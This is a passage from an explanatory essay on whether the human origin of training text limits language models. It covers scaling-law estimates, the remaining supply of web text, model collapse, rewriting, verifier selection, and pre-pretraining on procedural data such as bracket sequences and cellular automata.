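410.7 / (15 × 10¹²)^0.2849 = 410.7 / 5,674 = 0.072.

Ten times more text divides this by 10^0.2849, or 1.93, which leaves 0.038, so the loss falls by 0.035 whatever the size of the model. The table compares this drop with those predicted by the refit and by a third set of constants. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the third set to results on a public collection of web text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023).

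| Constants | E | Data term at 15 trillion | Data term at 150 trillion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.072 | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1.87 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

With the original constants, ten times more text lowers the predicted total loss of a trillion-parameter model from 1.80 to 1.77. Small differences in loss can matter. The predicted drop from Gopher to Chinchilla was only 0.046 with the same constants, and 0.026 with the refitted ones. On either fit, the drop from ten times more text would be about 70 to 75 per cent as large. This suggests a noticeable improvement rather than a transformation, although nobody knows whether a given drop in loss improves skill as much at this level as it did in 2022.

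Adding text helps far more where text is scarce. Increasing the training text from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.54 with the original constants and 0.61 with the refit, at least fifteen times the gain from 15 to 150 trillion. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula doesn't account for what a model can carry over from one language or subject to another. Still, it is much more plausible that the amount of text limits models in a language with little text online than in English.

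All these predictions go well beyond the evidence. The largest training sets behind the original formula had 500 billion tokens, and 150 trillion is 300 times as many. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits its own data well but predicts larger runs less accurately the further they are from that data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which model size and data interact instead of contributing separately. On one large collection of runs, this version predicted the effect of more data with less than half the original formula's error. The gain from ten times as much text is probably a few hundredths, but the fits can't establish whether it is 0.02 or 0.04.

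### The floor is not a limit on ability

E measures how unpredictable human text is, not how much a model can learn from it. Adding a century of winning lottery numbers to the training data would raise E, because no predictor could guess them, but a model could still learn just as much from the rest of the text. As Yudkowsky's lists of products show, a model whose loss had reached E could have abilities that the people who wrote its training text lacked.

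No one knows how close current models are to the floor, either. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the floor, E, at 1.69, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at 1.82 from largely the same training runs. These estimates differ by about 0.12, which is more than the estimated gap between the floor and the loss of a trillion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. That gap is the sum of the model and data terms, which is 0.11 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.06 with Besiroglu's.

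A more basic problem for the dispute over provenance is that people wrote all the text behind these curves. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web pages and on code from GitHub and found similar scaling, but people wrote the code too. Scaling laws therefore fill in only the human-text row of the four-model experiment. They can show that more human text helps, but not whether the same amount of data from another source would help more.

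Scaling laws can make it hard to see when a model is limited by its text being human rather than by the amount of text. In the tide example, a hundred times more logbook entries raised the score from 52 to only 55 per cent. A scaling law fitted to the logbooks could still show the loss falling smoothly, because the model would be getting better at predicting what harbourmasters write, including their mistakes. A smooth curve is therefore good evidence that a model can still learn from more text, but it is no evidence that the model can learn everything a user wants that way.

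### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of public text from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. Using averages of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, and allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimated 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this is spam, duplication or otherwise poor text, and they expected only 10 to 40 per cent of the deduplicated web to be useful, but developers can train on good text more than once. After adjusting for both quality and repetition, Epoch AI, the research institute that published the work, put the effective stock, which counts some text more than once, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

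The forecast of when developers would use up the stock depends on how fast training sets grow. The largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and the size had historically grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Continuing that trend gives 58 trillion in 2026 and about 330 trillion in 2028. The forecast's median year for using up the stock is 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers often train a small model on more text than the 20-to-1 ratio recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. The stock would last until 2027 if they exceeded the ratio fivefold, and only until 2025 if they exceeded it a hundredfold.

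Training sets of known size are still much smaller than the stock of human text. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of the stock, and Olmo 3, from 2025, used 5.9 trillion. But several leading developers do not disclose their figures. In June 2026, Patel put the leading models at between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens. That range includes both the trend figure of 58 trillion and use of the entire stock, so the public record neither confirms nor refutes the forecast.

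In an earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, Epoch AI predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It moved the date later mainly because other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and scientific papers, and that repeating text in training does little harm at first. The first finding increased the estimated supply about fivefold. So far, the predicted date has depended at least as much on what counts as usable text as on how much people have written.

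Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of human text. But using private messages would violate people's privacy, and at current growth rates even a total stock of three quadrillion tokens would delay running out of text by only about a year and a half. Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce only 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

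The scaling formula implies, however, that running out of text would matter less than it might seem from these numbers. Going from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would lower the loss by 0.042 with the original constants or 0.021 with the refit. Unlimited text beyond that could lower it by at most another 0.031 or 0.011, respectively. The shortage looks more serious for a laboratory that wants to keep increasing its computing power in the same way, because model size and text grow together under the formula.

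### Getting more out of the same text

If text is scarce, a developer can train on it repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues studied this systematically in 2023. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for their models and data, up to four passes over the text were almost as good as fresh text, but the benefit of each further pass dropped quickly. Villalobos and colleagues took from the same study an upper range of 3 to 15 times for how far repetition can stretch a data set. Their forecast assumed no more than 5 because the higher figures would require very wasteful training.

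The 2023 formula assumed that another pass over the same text never does harm, but Kim and colleagues later found that it can. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for excessive repetition to the formula. Strong weight decay, the form of regularization used in both studies, cut the penalty by about 70 per cent. Beyond a certain computing budget, though, further repetition still did harm, and it was better to enlarge the model. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that models also tolerate far more repetition of a scarce kind of text, such as text in a small language, when developers mix it with plentiful general text.

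Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay for their largest models was 30 times the standard value. Combined with unlimited model size, this was equivalent to having 2.29 times as much text, and averaging models accounted for the rest of the 5.17-fold saving. Both figures are extrapolations to infinitely large models or infinitely many of them, but averaging five real models with 1.4 billion parameters each gave a 3.75-fold saving. A single 300-million-parameter model trained on the outputs of eight models of that size kept 83 per cent of the improvement from averaging them.

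The team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted curves for how each method improves with more text. All the curves fell at nearly the same rate and levelled off at nearly the same loss, between 1.89 and 1.96. If this holds, a better method has the same effect at every scale as multiplying the available text by a fixed factor, but it doesn't lower the loss that unlimited text would reach. However, the curves were fitted to only four amounts of text, the largest of which was about a ten-thousandth of the amount used to train Llama 3.

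In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing Llama model on mathematical text. Eight models, averaged together, scored 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests after training on 4 billion tokens, compared with 39.2 per cent for one model trained on 73 billion. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed, but part of it reflects weak settings in the comparison. With a smaller batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment), a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens rose from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent.

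A benchmark called Slowrun has since turned this into a competition. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and practically unlimited computing power, and try to reach the lowest loss on other text from the same collection. Averaging eight ordinary models, each trained for 32 passes, works as well as having about 10 times as much text. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 12.9 times by getting many models out of a few training runs. The program repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and saves a copy of the model at each low point. Each new copy also learns to match the probabilities of the one before it. The program then uses a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the final average.

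Even this method has diminishing returns. Going from 256 to 960 passes increased the saving only from about 12 times to 12.9. The resulting models also remain weak, since a loss equivalent to having more than a billion tokens is still that of a model trained on very little text. The best version got 49 per cent on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing gives about 25 per cent.

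### People learn from far less

One hundred million tokens is less language than a child encounters while growing up, and most children end up knowing more school science than that model. Sutskever's argument for the learner hypothesis rests on such comparisons of sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of a given amount of data. Patel quantified the comparison in a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Llama 3's 15 trillion is about 75,000 times the human figure, and Patel puts the ratio at close to a million for the largest training sets.

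Part of the gap might come from size, because larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel estimates that the leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. In response to this explanation, he used the scaling formula to calculate how much text a developer could save with a model of unlimited size.

1. For a fixed computing budget, the best choice of N and D is the point where making the model 1 per cent larger and using 1 per cent less text leaves the loss unchanged. There, α times the model term equals β times the data term.
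2. With α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the model term is therefore 0.84 times the data term, and the two together are 1.84 times the data term.
3. With unlimited parameters the model term vanishes, so the data term alone can grow to 1.84 times its old size without increasing the loss.
4. The data term is proportional to 1/D^β, so the amount of text can shrink by a factor of 1.84^(1/0.2849), or about 8.5.

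The refitted constants give a factor of about 7, which Patel rounds to 10. This factor does not depend on how much text the model started with. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens could shrink to a little under 2 trillion, still thousands of times more than a person gets. Epoch AI used the same formula to estimate that, once developers have used all 300 trillion tokens, enlarging models could add only the equivalent of about 100 times more computing power before progress levels off.

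The calculation is sound for the training recipe behind the formula, in which one model sees each token once, but it does not set a limit for neural networks in general. The savings on Slowrun are already slightly larger, though they are measured against a different baseline. The largest of them, about 13-fold, is also tiny compared with a ratio of 75,000. Either people learn in a very different way, or the two figures do not measure the same thing.

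The scaling formula predicts next-token loss, and Shlegeris and colleagues found that people do worse than small language models by that measure. A loss curve therefore can't show that people learn more efficiently than models. The comparison has to be about skills, but people and models learn different ones. A model covers law, medicine and dozens of languages, which no one learns from 200 million words. To measure the gap properly, researchers would need to know how much text a model requires to match a teenager only in what the teenager can do.

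A common objection is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to store anything like a trained network. It is only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and objectives for learning that takes place during life. The argument from size is not decisive, since a short program can produce a great deal of structure. But if evolution did give people better settings and objectives, it made them better learners, which supports the learner hypothesis.

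Patel adds that a head start would not explain why models continue to need so much data after pretraining. An educated person can pick up a new programming language without a hundred professors, whereas AI developers buy large numbers of expert examples for each new skill. The comparison leaves out what a model can learn from a manual in its prompt, without further training. And developers may buy so many examples because they want reliable performance on every common task, not because a model could learn nothing from fewer.

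The other objection is that people learn from their senses as well as from words. Patel accepts that this would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Epoch AI counts a second of video as about 30 tokens, so eighteen years of sight, at sixteen waking hours a day, would come to roughly 11 billion. Llama 3's training set would then be about 1,300 times as large as a person's, rather than 75,000 times, which is still far too large a gap for larger models or better training to close.

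Patel doubts that the senses explain much, because people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may even take in much less language than the 200 million words in his estimate. This shows that neither sight nor hearing is indispensable, but sensory experience as a whole could still add a lot, because a blind person still hears and handles things, and a deaf person still sees. The gap may therefore be due partly to the source of the data, as in Sutskever's comparison with a teenager.

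## Experiments that train on text written by models

A developer who runs short of human text can have a language model generate almost any amount of additional text. If training on that text produced better models than training on human text, it would be only weak evidence that the human origin of text limits models. The output of a model that learned from human text is still indirectly human, unless something outside the model selects or corrects it.

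Another complication is that the model that writes the text has nearly always been trained on far more human text than the model that learns from it. If the second model improves, it may be because it indirectly learns some of what the first model learned from that extra human text.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiments of this kind, in which each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. Rare content disappears first. Later, the output varies much less and has little in common with the original data. The researchers call this process model collapse.

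Its main cause is sampling. Suppose one human text in a thousand mentions a certain rare bird, and a model learns this proportion perfectly.

1. The model writes 1,000 texts. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent.
2. If none does, the next model learns that nobody ever mentions the bird, and no later generation can bring it back.
3. If two texts happen to mention it, the next model learns a proportion of two in a thousand, and the process continues from there.

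The proportion drifts up and down at random, but once it reaches zero it stays there. After enough generations, either every text mentions the bird or none does. The chance that every text does equals the original proportion, so the bird has a 99.9 per cent chance of disappearing from the texts. Real models can add further errors when the network is too small to represent its data accurately or training stops short of the best fit. But real data sets have far more than a thousand texts. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates that fairly common words could survive a very large number of generations if the models estimate frequencies nearly as well as possible.

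Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a data set of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and so on. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, rose from 20 to 28 on real Wikipedia text, so the loss rose from about 3.0 to 3.3. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the human text in every generation, performance got only slightly worse. Asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the original model wrote about architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

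The collapse was probably faster because the models wrote with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search removes unusual wordings in every generation, in addition to those that disappear by chance.

### What happens if the original text stays

In most of the early experiments, the new text replaced the old. On the internet, old pages mostly stay up while new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of short stories and had each model write a new set of the same size. The next model then learned either from the new set alone or from all the sets so far. Loss rose from generation to generation when the new set replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the sets accumulated.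 The larger amount of data does not explain this difference, because loss still rose, though more slowly, when the models learned only from new stories but had as many of them as in the accumulated sets.

They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, where the model only fits a straight-line relationship. If E is the error of the first model, the error after n generations is

n × E with replacement, and (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E with accumulation.

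After ten generations, the error is 10E with replacement and 1.55E with accumulation, and the latter never exceeds 1.65E however many generations follow. Accumulation limits the error because the i-th generation supplies only 1/i of the data its successor learns from, so each new generation's noise has less effect than the last one's.

Accumulation limits the damage, but in this formula it never makes a later model better than the first, which learned from the original data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a similar finding, that the final model performs worse than one trained only on real data. The standard remedy, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is therefore to keep human text in the mixture.

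In Gerstgrasser's experiment, keeping the "original" stories prevented collapse even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them. The protection therefore came from keeping the first sample, rather than from any special quality of human text.

### Slower gains from model-written text

Even a single round of training on model-written text can help less than training on human text. In *Regurgitative Training*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 5,000 German sentences from the European Parliament with English translations, and varied only the source of the translations. Human translations clearly improved the model. Its own translations made no significant difference, GPT-4's helped slightly, and those of Llama 2, a weaker translator, made it worse. Training GPT-3.5 on twenty times as many of its own translations did not help either.

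The scoring may have exaggerated the human advantage. Zhang and colleagues used BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, so a correct translation in different words loses points. A model trained on the Parliament's own translations would have learned their phrasing. However, the model-written translations did contain more errors and fewer different words (13,690 for GPT-3.5, compared with 14,604 for the human translators).

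The team also trained small translation models from scratch, one on 50,000 human-translated sentences and another on 500,000. For the first 190,000 additional sentences, the weaker model did better with translations by the stronger model than with new human ones. Its gains from the stronger model's translations levelled off at around 300,000 sentences, and after that human translations were better. This is what one would expect if the stronger model was passing on what it had learned from its additional human text, until little was left.

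### Rewriting web pages

Developers have had more success with models that rewrite existing text than with models that write from scratch. A model might rewrite a rambling forum post as an encyclopedia entry, or as questions and answers.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison, covering more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The synthetic text came from a 7-billion-parameter model, which either rewrote web pages or wrote textbook chapters on topics taken from them. Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on the original web text, and training on textbooks alone was notably worse. But on the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with 5 to 10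 times less training. The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30 per cent.

Some papers, such as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), still warn that even a small share of model-written text can cause collapse. Kang and colleagues found no sign of this with rewritten text, although they tested only one generation. Models trained on the textbooks did show some of the harm that the theory of collapse predicts.

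Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter rewriter produced better training text than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion rewriter did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse. If the gain from rewriting came mainly from the rewriter's own knowledge, the largest model, which presumably knows the most, should have produced the best text. The result suggests that much of the benefit comes from presenting the same content more clearly. The web text in the comparison was also unfiltered, so some of the benefit may come from cleanup that ordinary filtering could partly have achieved.

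DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, tested more directly whether rewriting can make up for missing human text. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), it trained billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 14 tests.

| Training data | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of human text, read twice | 45.5 |
| 20 billion tokens of human text, read once | 46.2 |
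| 10 billion tokens of human text, plus continuations by a model | 46.2 |
| 10 billion tokens of good human text, plus rewritten versions of it | 49.2 |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4 |

Doubling the human text raised the score by 0.7 points, while rewriting text the model already had raised it by 3.7. The rewritten text also did better than a mixture that scored 48.6, in which the second half was rewritten from new but lower-quality pages. On these tests, the form of the text mattered more than its amount.

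One possible reason for the gain is that the tests consist largely of questions, while less than 3 per cent of web text is conversational. But adding more natural conversation helped only modestly, so a match in style can't explain the whole gain. The continuations have a more serious problem, which DatologyAI acknowledges. The model that wrote them was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could have added knowledge from that training. The same is true of the models DatologyAI used for rewriting.

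Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, were more careful to exclude outside knowledge. They gave models only a tenth of the human text recommended for their size, and trained a small rewriter with rewards for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source, and choosing material that those models had not yet learned. This training raised the share of the rewriter's question-and-answer versions that were faithful to the page from 35 to 96 per cent.

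A model with 2 billion parameters and 4 billion tokens of human text averaged 54.5 per cent on nine tests with repetition and 58.6 with rewriting. Training on 70 billion tokens of human text without repetition gave 57.8. Across three model sizes, rewriting was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much text as repetition. Removing the reward for faithfulness lowered the smallest model's average from 50.3 to 48.5. If the gains had come from knowledge that the rewriter added, removing this reward should have helped, because it gave the rewriter more freedom.

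These results confirm the 2025 findings under stricter conditions, but they don't show that rewriting can replace new text in general. Training on the larger supply of human text still gave better scores on three of the nine tests, including HellaSwag, which measures how well a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. The rewriter also used a collection of instruction tasks to choose its material, which may have made the text more similar in style to the tests. Better-regularized training, like that of Kim and colleagues, might also have made repetition more competitive.

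### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

A more ambitious approach is to recover the reasoning that a text leaves out. Suppose a web page states that if two consecutive square numbers differ by 35, the larger is 324. The missing reasoning is that (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, so n is 17 and the larger square is 18². A model trained only on the page has to reconstruct this reasoning or memorize the answer.

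In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, write such reasoning for 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. They then continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model, for a total of 8 billion tokens in each run, and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training data | Score on MATH (per cent) |
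|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7 |
| 8 billion different tokens of human text | 11.2 |
| Rewritten pages with reasoning steps added | 19.4 |
| Original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4 |

Training on nearly seventeen times as much human text roughly doubled the score, while training with the inferred thoughts more than quadrupled it. But GPT-4o-mini, which inferred the thoughts, was much better at mathematics than the model trained on them, so the thoughts contained skill GPT-4o-mini had acquired elsewhere.

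The researchers therefore also had a model write its own thoughts, after a start on 240 million tokens with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. For each passage of human text, the model proposed four possible thoughts. A formula gave each one a weight of

p(thought, passage) / p(thought given passage),

using the model's own probabilities. The weight is high if the thought is plausible by itself and makes the passage that follows easy to predict. It is lower if the model would write the thought readily anyway once it had seen the passage. The program picked one thought at random in proportion to the weights, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on the results. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when the researchers fine-tuned the models before testing.

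This is the best evidence in the group that a model can get more out of human text without continued help from a stronger one. It doesn't contradict the theory of collapse, because the human text stayed in every round and partly checked the model's output. The model's thoughts tended to get a low weight if they led away from what the author wrote. The result still depends on initial help from GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers tested the method only on mathematics with a small model.

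### What a checker adds

Human text checks a model's reasoning only indirectly, since a bad argument can make a true sentence easy to predict. A verifier tests the output itself. If a model attempts 1,000 programming exercises and gets 30 per cent of them right, a perfect verifier that runs every program will keep only the 300 correct ones.

| Training data | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
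| All attempts, no checker | 300 | 700 |
| One attempt per exercise, perfect checker | 300 | 0 |
| Eight attempts per exercise, perfect checker, one right answer kept | 942 | 0 |

A new model that perfectly imitated the unchecked answers would be right 30 per cent of the time, the same as the model that wrote them. Checking the answers adds information that the first model could not supply about which of its attempts were right. Each verdict gives about 0.88 bits of information to an observer who can't run the programs. The checker only has to be able to test programs, not write them.

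The figure of 942 assumes that the model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each exercise and that its attempts are independent, so the probability that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸. If the model always solves the same 300 exercises and never the other 700, eight attempts still solve only those 300, because a checker can only select from answers the model sometimes produces.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's output could be improved by selecting among its answers. They trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). Its first answer was correct to within 1 per cent in 20.2 per cent of cases, and at least one of its 50 leading candidates was correct in 60.4 per cent. But the candidate to which the network gave the highest probability was correct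 in only 19.2 per cent of cases, so the network could often produce the right answer without being able to pick it out.

Real checkers make mistakes, and Feng and colleagues worked out how many are tolerable in a simplified case with yes-or-no questions and unlimited data. Let φ be the share of right answers that the checker keeps and ψ the share of wrong ones it lets through. Training then leads to perfect accuracy if the writer's error rate is below

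1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and to complete failure if it is above. This amounts to asking whether right answers outnumber wrong ones after the check. With no checker, φ and ψ are both 1, and the limit is 50 per cent, so a writer that is wrong 70 per cent of the time fails. A checker that keeps 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones raises the limit to 82 per cent, so the same writer now succeeds.

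Over many rounds, a checker's biases matter more. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved for linear regression that repeated training on checked output brings the model to the centre of the checker's knowledge. If the checker is biased, early gains level off and can turn into losses. A more capable model is not necessarily a better checker. When Feng and colleagues used Llama 2 to write news summaries, selecting them with the newer Llama 3 gave worse results than selecting them with Llama 2 itself.

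### Which results concern quantity and which provenance

The results on rewriting and inferred thoughts mainly concern the quantity of text. A faithful rewrite adds no facts, yet in Yu and Xiong's experiments it helped models as much as several times as much human text. Models had apparently run short of text partly because they had not learned all they could from what they had. This also gives some support to the learner hypothesis, because a better learner might have got the same benefit from the original wording. Finzi and colleagues' chess models, which learned different things from the same games in a different order, also give it some support.

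In some of these experiments, models trained on model-written text did better than models trained on an equal amount of new human text. This resembles what the provenance hypothesis predicts, but the content still came from people, either through the pages being rewritten or through the earlier training data of the model that wrote the text.

Experiments that use a checker to select model-written text bear more directly on whether human origin matters, provided that the check doesn't rely on human judgement. A language model that grades summaries applies standards it learned from people, whereas running a program gives a result that no author had to know. Feng and colleagues showed that even imperfect selection can produce a model better than the one that wrote the data. However, their matrix experiment can't show that selection overcomes a limit of human text, because a program calculated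 the answers in the original training set.

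## Experiments that train on data no human wrote

Procedural data, which simple rules generate without any human text, allows a stricter test. If it improves a language model more than extra human text does, the advantage can't come from knowledge that another model learned from human text. A model can't learn English from such data, so researchers use it in a short first stage, called pre-pretraining, and then train on human text as usual.

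1. A program generates procedural data, and a network with random starting weights learns to predict it token by token.
2. The researchers usually discard the embedding table (the list of numbers that stands for each token) and the output layer, because the procedural data and English have no tokens in common. They keep the rest of the network.
3. The network trains on human text, and the researchers compare it with one that started this stage from random weights.

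A further network, whose first stage also uses human text, shows whether extra training alone explains any gain.

### Brackets and automata as training data

Michael Hu and colleagues introduced bracket sequences as a first stage of training in 2025, and Stern and colleagues describe the program that generates them. There are 128 types of bracket, each with an opening and a closing token, which makes 256 tokens. At each position, the program opens a new bracket with probability 0.5 and otherwise closes one of the types that are open. It must open one if none is open and close one if the nesting is 16 deep. In a strict k-Dyck sequence, where k is the number of types, the last bracket to open is the first to close, as in ([()][]). In k-Shuffle Dyck, the version that worked best, brackets of different types can cross, as in ([)]. To predict either kind of sequence, a model has to know which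 brackets are still open, including some that may have opened long before.

Cellular automata offer more variety. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten colours. As in the Game of Life, a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours, but here the rule is a tiny neural network with random weights, and each sequence gets a new one. A program fills the grid with random colours, applies the rule repeatedly, and keeps the result only if a standard compression tool can't shrink it to half its size, because very compressible sequences tend to be dull.

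To turn the grids into tokens, the program cuts each one into 36 blocks of two by two cells. Four cells with ten possible colours each give 10,000 possible blocks, and each block has its own token. A block with the colours 3, 0, 7 and 1 becomes token 3 + 0 × 10 + 7 × 100 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,703. With a start and an end marker, a grid takes 38 tokens, so about 27 successive grids fit into a sequence of 1,024. Each sequence has a new rule, so a model can't memorize the rules and has to work out each one from the first few grids and apply it to the rest.

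### Automata before English

Lee's team trained models on 164 million tokens generated by automata and then on human text. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters and 9 billion tokens of web text, the automaton stage lowered perplexity from 14.66 to 13.82 (5.7 per cent). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The loss fell by about 0.06. On educational web pages, the improvement grew from 4 to 6 per cent with a model of 3 billion parameters and correspondingly more text. That model reached the final perplexity of a model trained without the automaton stage 1.6 times as fast, counting the automaton tokens.

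In the most surprising comparison, one group of models got 1.6 billion tokens of human text in the first stage, ten times as many tokens as the automaton models got, and kept its embeddings afterwards. The automaton models still had about 5 per cent lower perplexity. This seems to fit the provenance hypothesis, but the human-text models may have been at a disadvantage because Lee and colleagues restarted the optimizer between the stages. Stern and colleagues later found that doing so made their own human-text control worse.

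Gains on skill tests were smaller and less consistent. The table shows the percentage of problems that 1.6-billion-parameter models solved at least once in the allowed attempts.

| Test | Attempts | No first stage | Automata first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 32 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| HumanEval | 32 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
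| BigBench-Lite (mixed reasoning) | 1 | 15.4 | 15.0 |
| BigBench-Lite | 4 | 25.9 | 36.5 |

The only large gain is on BigBench-Lite with four attempts, and there is none with a single attempt. That suggests the automaton models gave more varied answers rather than more accurate ones.

The benefit seems to come from learning a general ability to use earlier tokens. Resetting the attention layers, which draw on those tokens, did the most damage after the first stage. Automaton training also produced 22 times as many induction-like heads as random networks have. When a token appears for the second time, these units draw on what followed it the first time. This fits the epiplexity argument that simple rules can produce structure worth learning. However, more automaton data was not always better, and the best kind depended on the text that followed. Automata that were hard to compress helped with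 web text, while more regular ones helped with computer code.

### Lists, music and proteins

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, reported gains from even less data. They used programs to generate short exercises, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates (turning "1 2 2" into "1 2"). After training on 2.1 million tokens of these exercises, a small model reached its usual loss on web text with only 55 per cent of the full 655 million tokens of text, nearly 300 million tokens fewer. The model needed 67 per cent of the usual data for code and 86 per cent for mathematics problems, though the mathematics result took 10.4 million tokens of exercises.

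Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the first stage helped only by giving the weights a better overall size. They shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys any pattern, and accuracy dropped sharply. Shuffling the tokens within each procedural sequence also removed the benefit. But they ran these checks on tiny two-layer networks, using tasks such as addition and looking up an item in a list, so the results don't establish why the larger models got better at predicting English. The research groups also disagree about where the useful knowledge is stored. Jiang's team found that for natural language it was mostly outside the attention layers.

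Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, compared a wider range of sources. They trained small models first on piano music, artificial grammars, cellular automata, protein sequences or random numbers, and then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. With the best sources, a model needed about 60 per cent of the usual number of tokens to match the final loss of a model trained without the first stage. Music and the grammars helped most, followed by the simpler of two kinds of automata. But the two most useful sources were also the ones that drew most on human work, since people compose music and the grammar rules came from a collection of analysed English sentences.

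A first stage of training on English Wikipedia lowered the loss by much more than any of these sources did, even though English was only one of the three languages. It also raised scores on language tests by a little over one percentage point, while none of the other sources had an effect on those scores that the researchers could clearly distinguish from zero.

Even training on the random numbers lowered the loss slightly, although they contain no pattern to learn. Veitsman and colleagues therefore suggest that a very simple adjustment to the starting weights might improve training.

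### A better starting point closes the gap

Stern and colleagues tested that possibility. They first repeated one of Lee's experiments, with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of web text. The automaton stage lowered perplexity by 5.4 per cent, less than the 8.6 per cent Lee's team had reported for a model of this size. Some of the original settings were unavailable, which may explain the difference.

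They then changed the standard deviation of the random numbers in the embedding table before training, from 1 in the original experiment to 0.02, a common default. The results table scales perplexity so that the original model without a first stage is at 100.

| Spread of the starting embeddings | No first stage | Automata first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 94.6 |
| 0.02 | 91.0 | about 91 |

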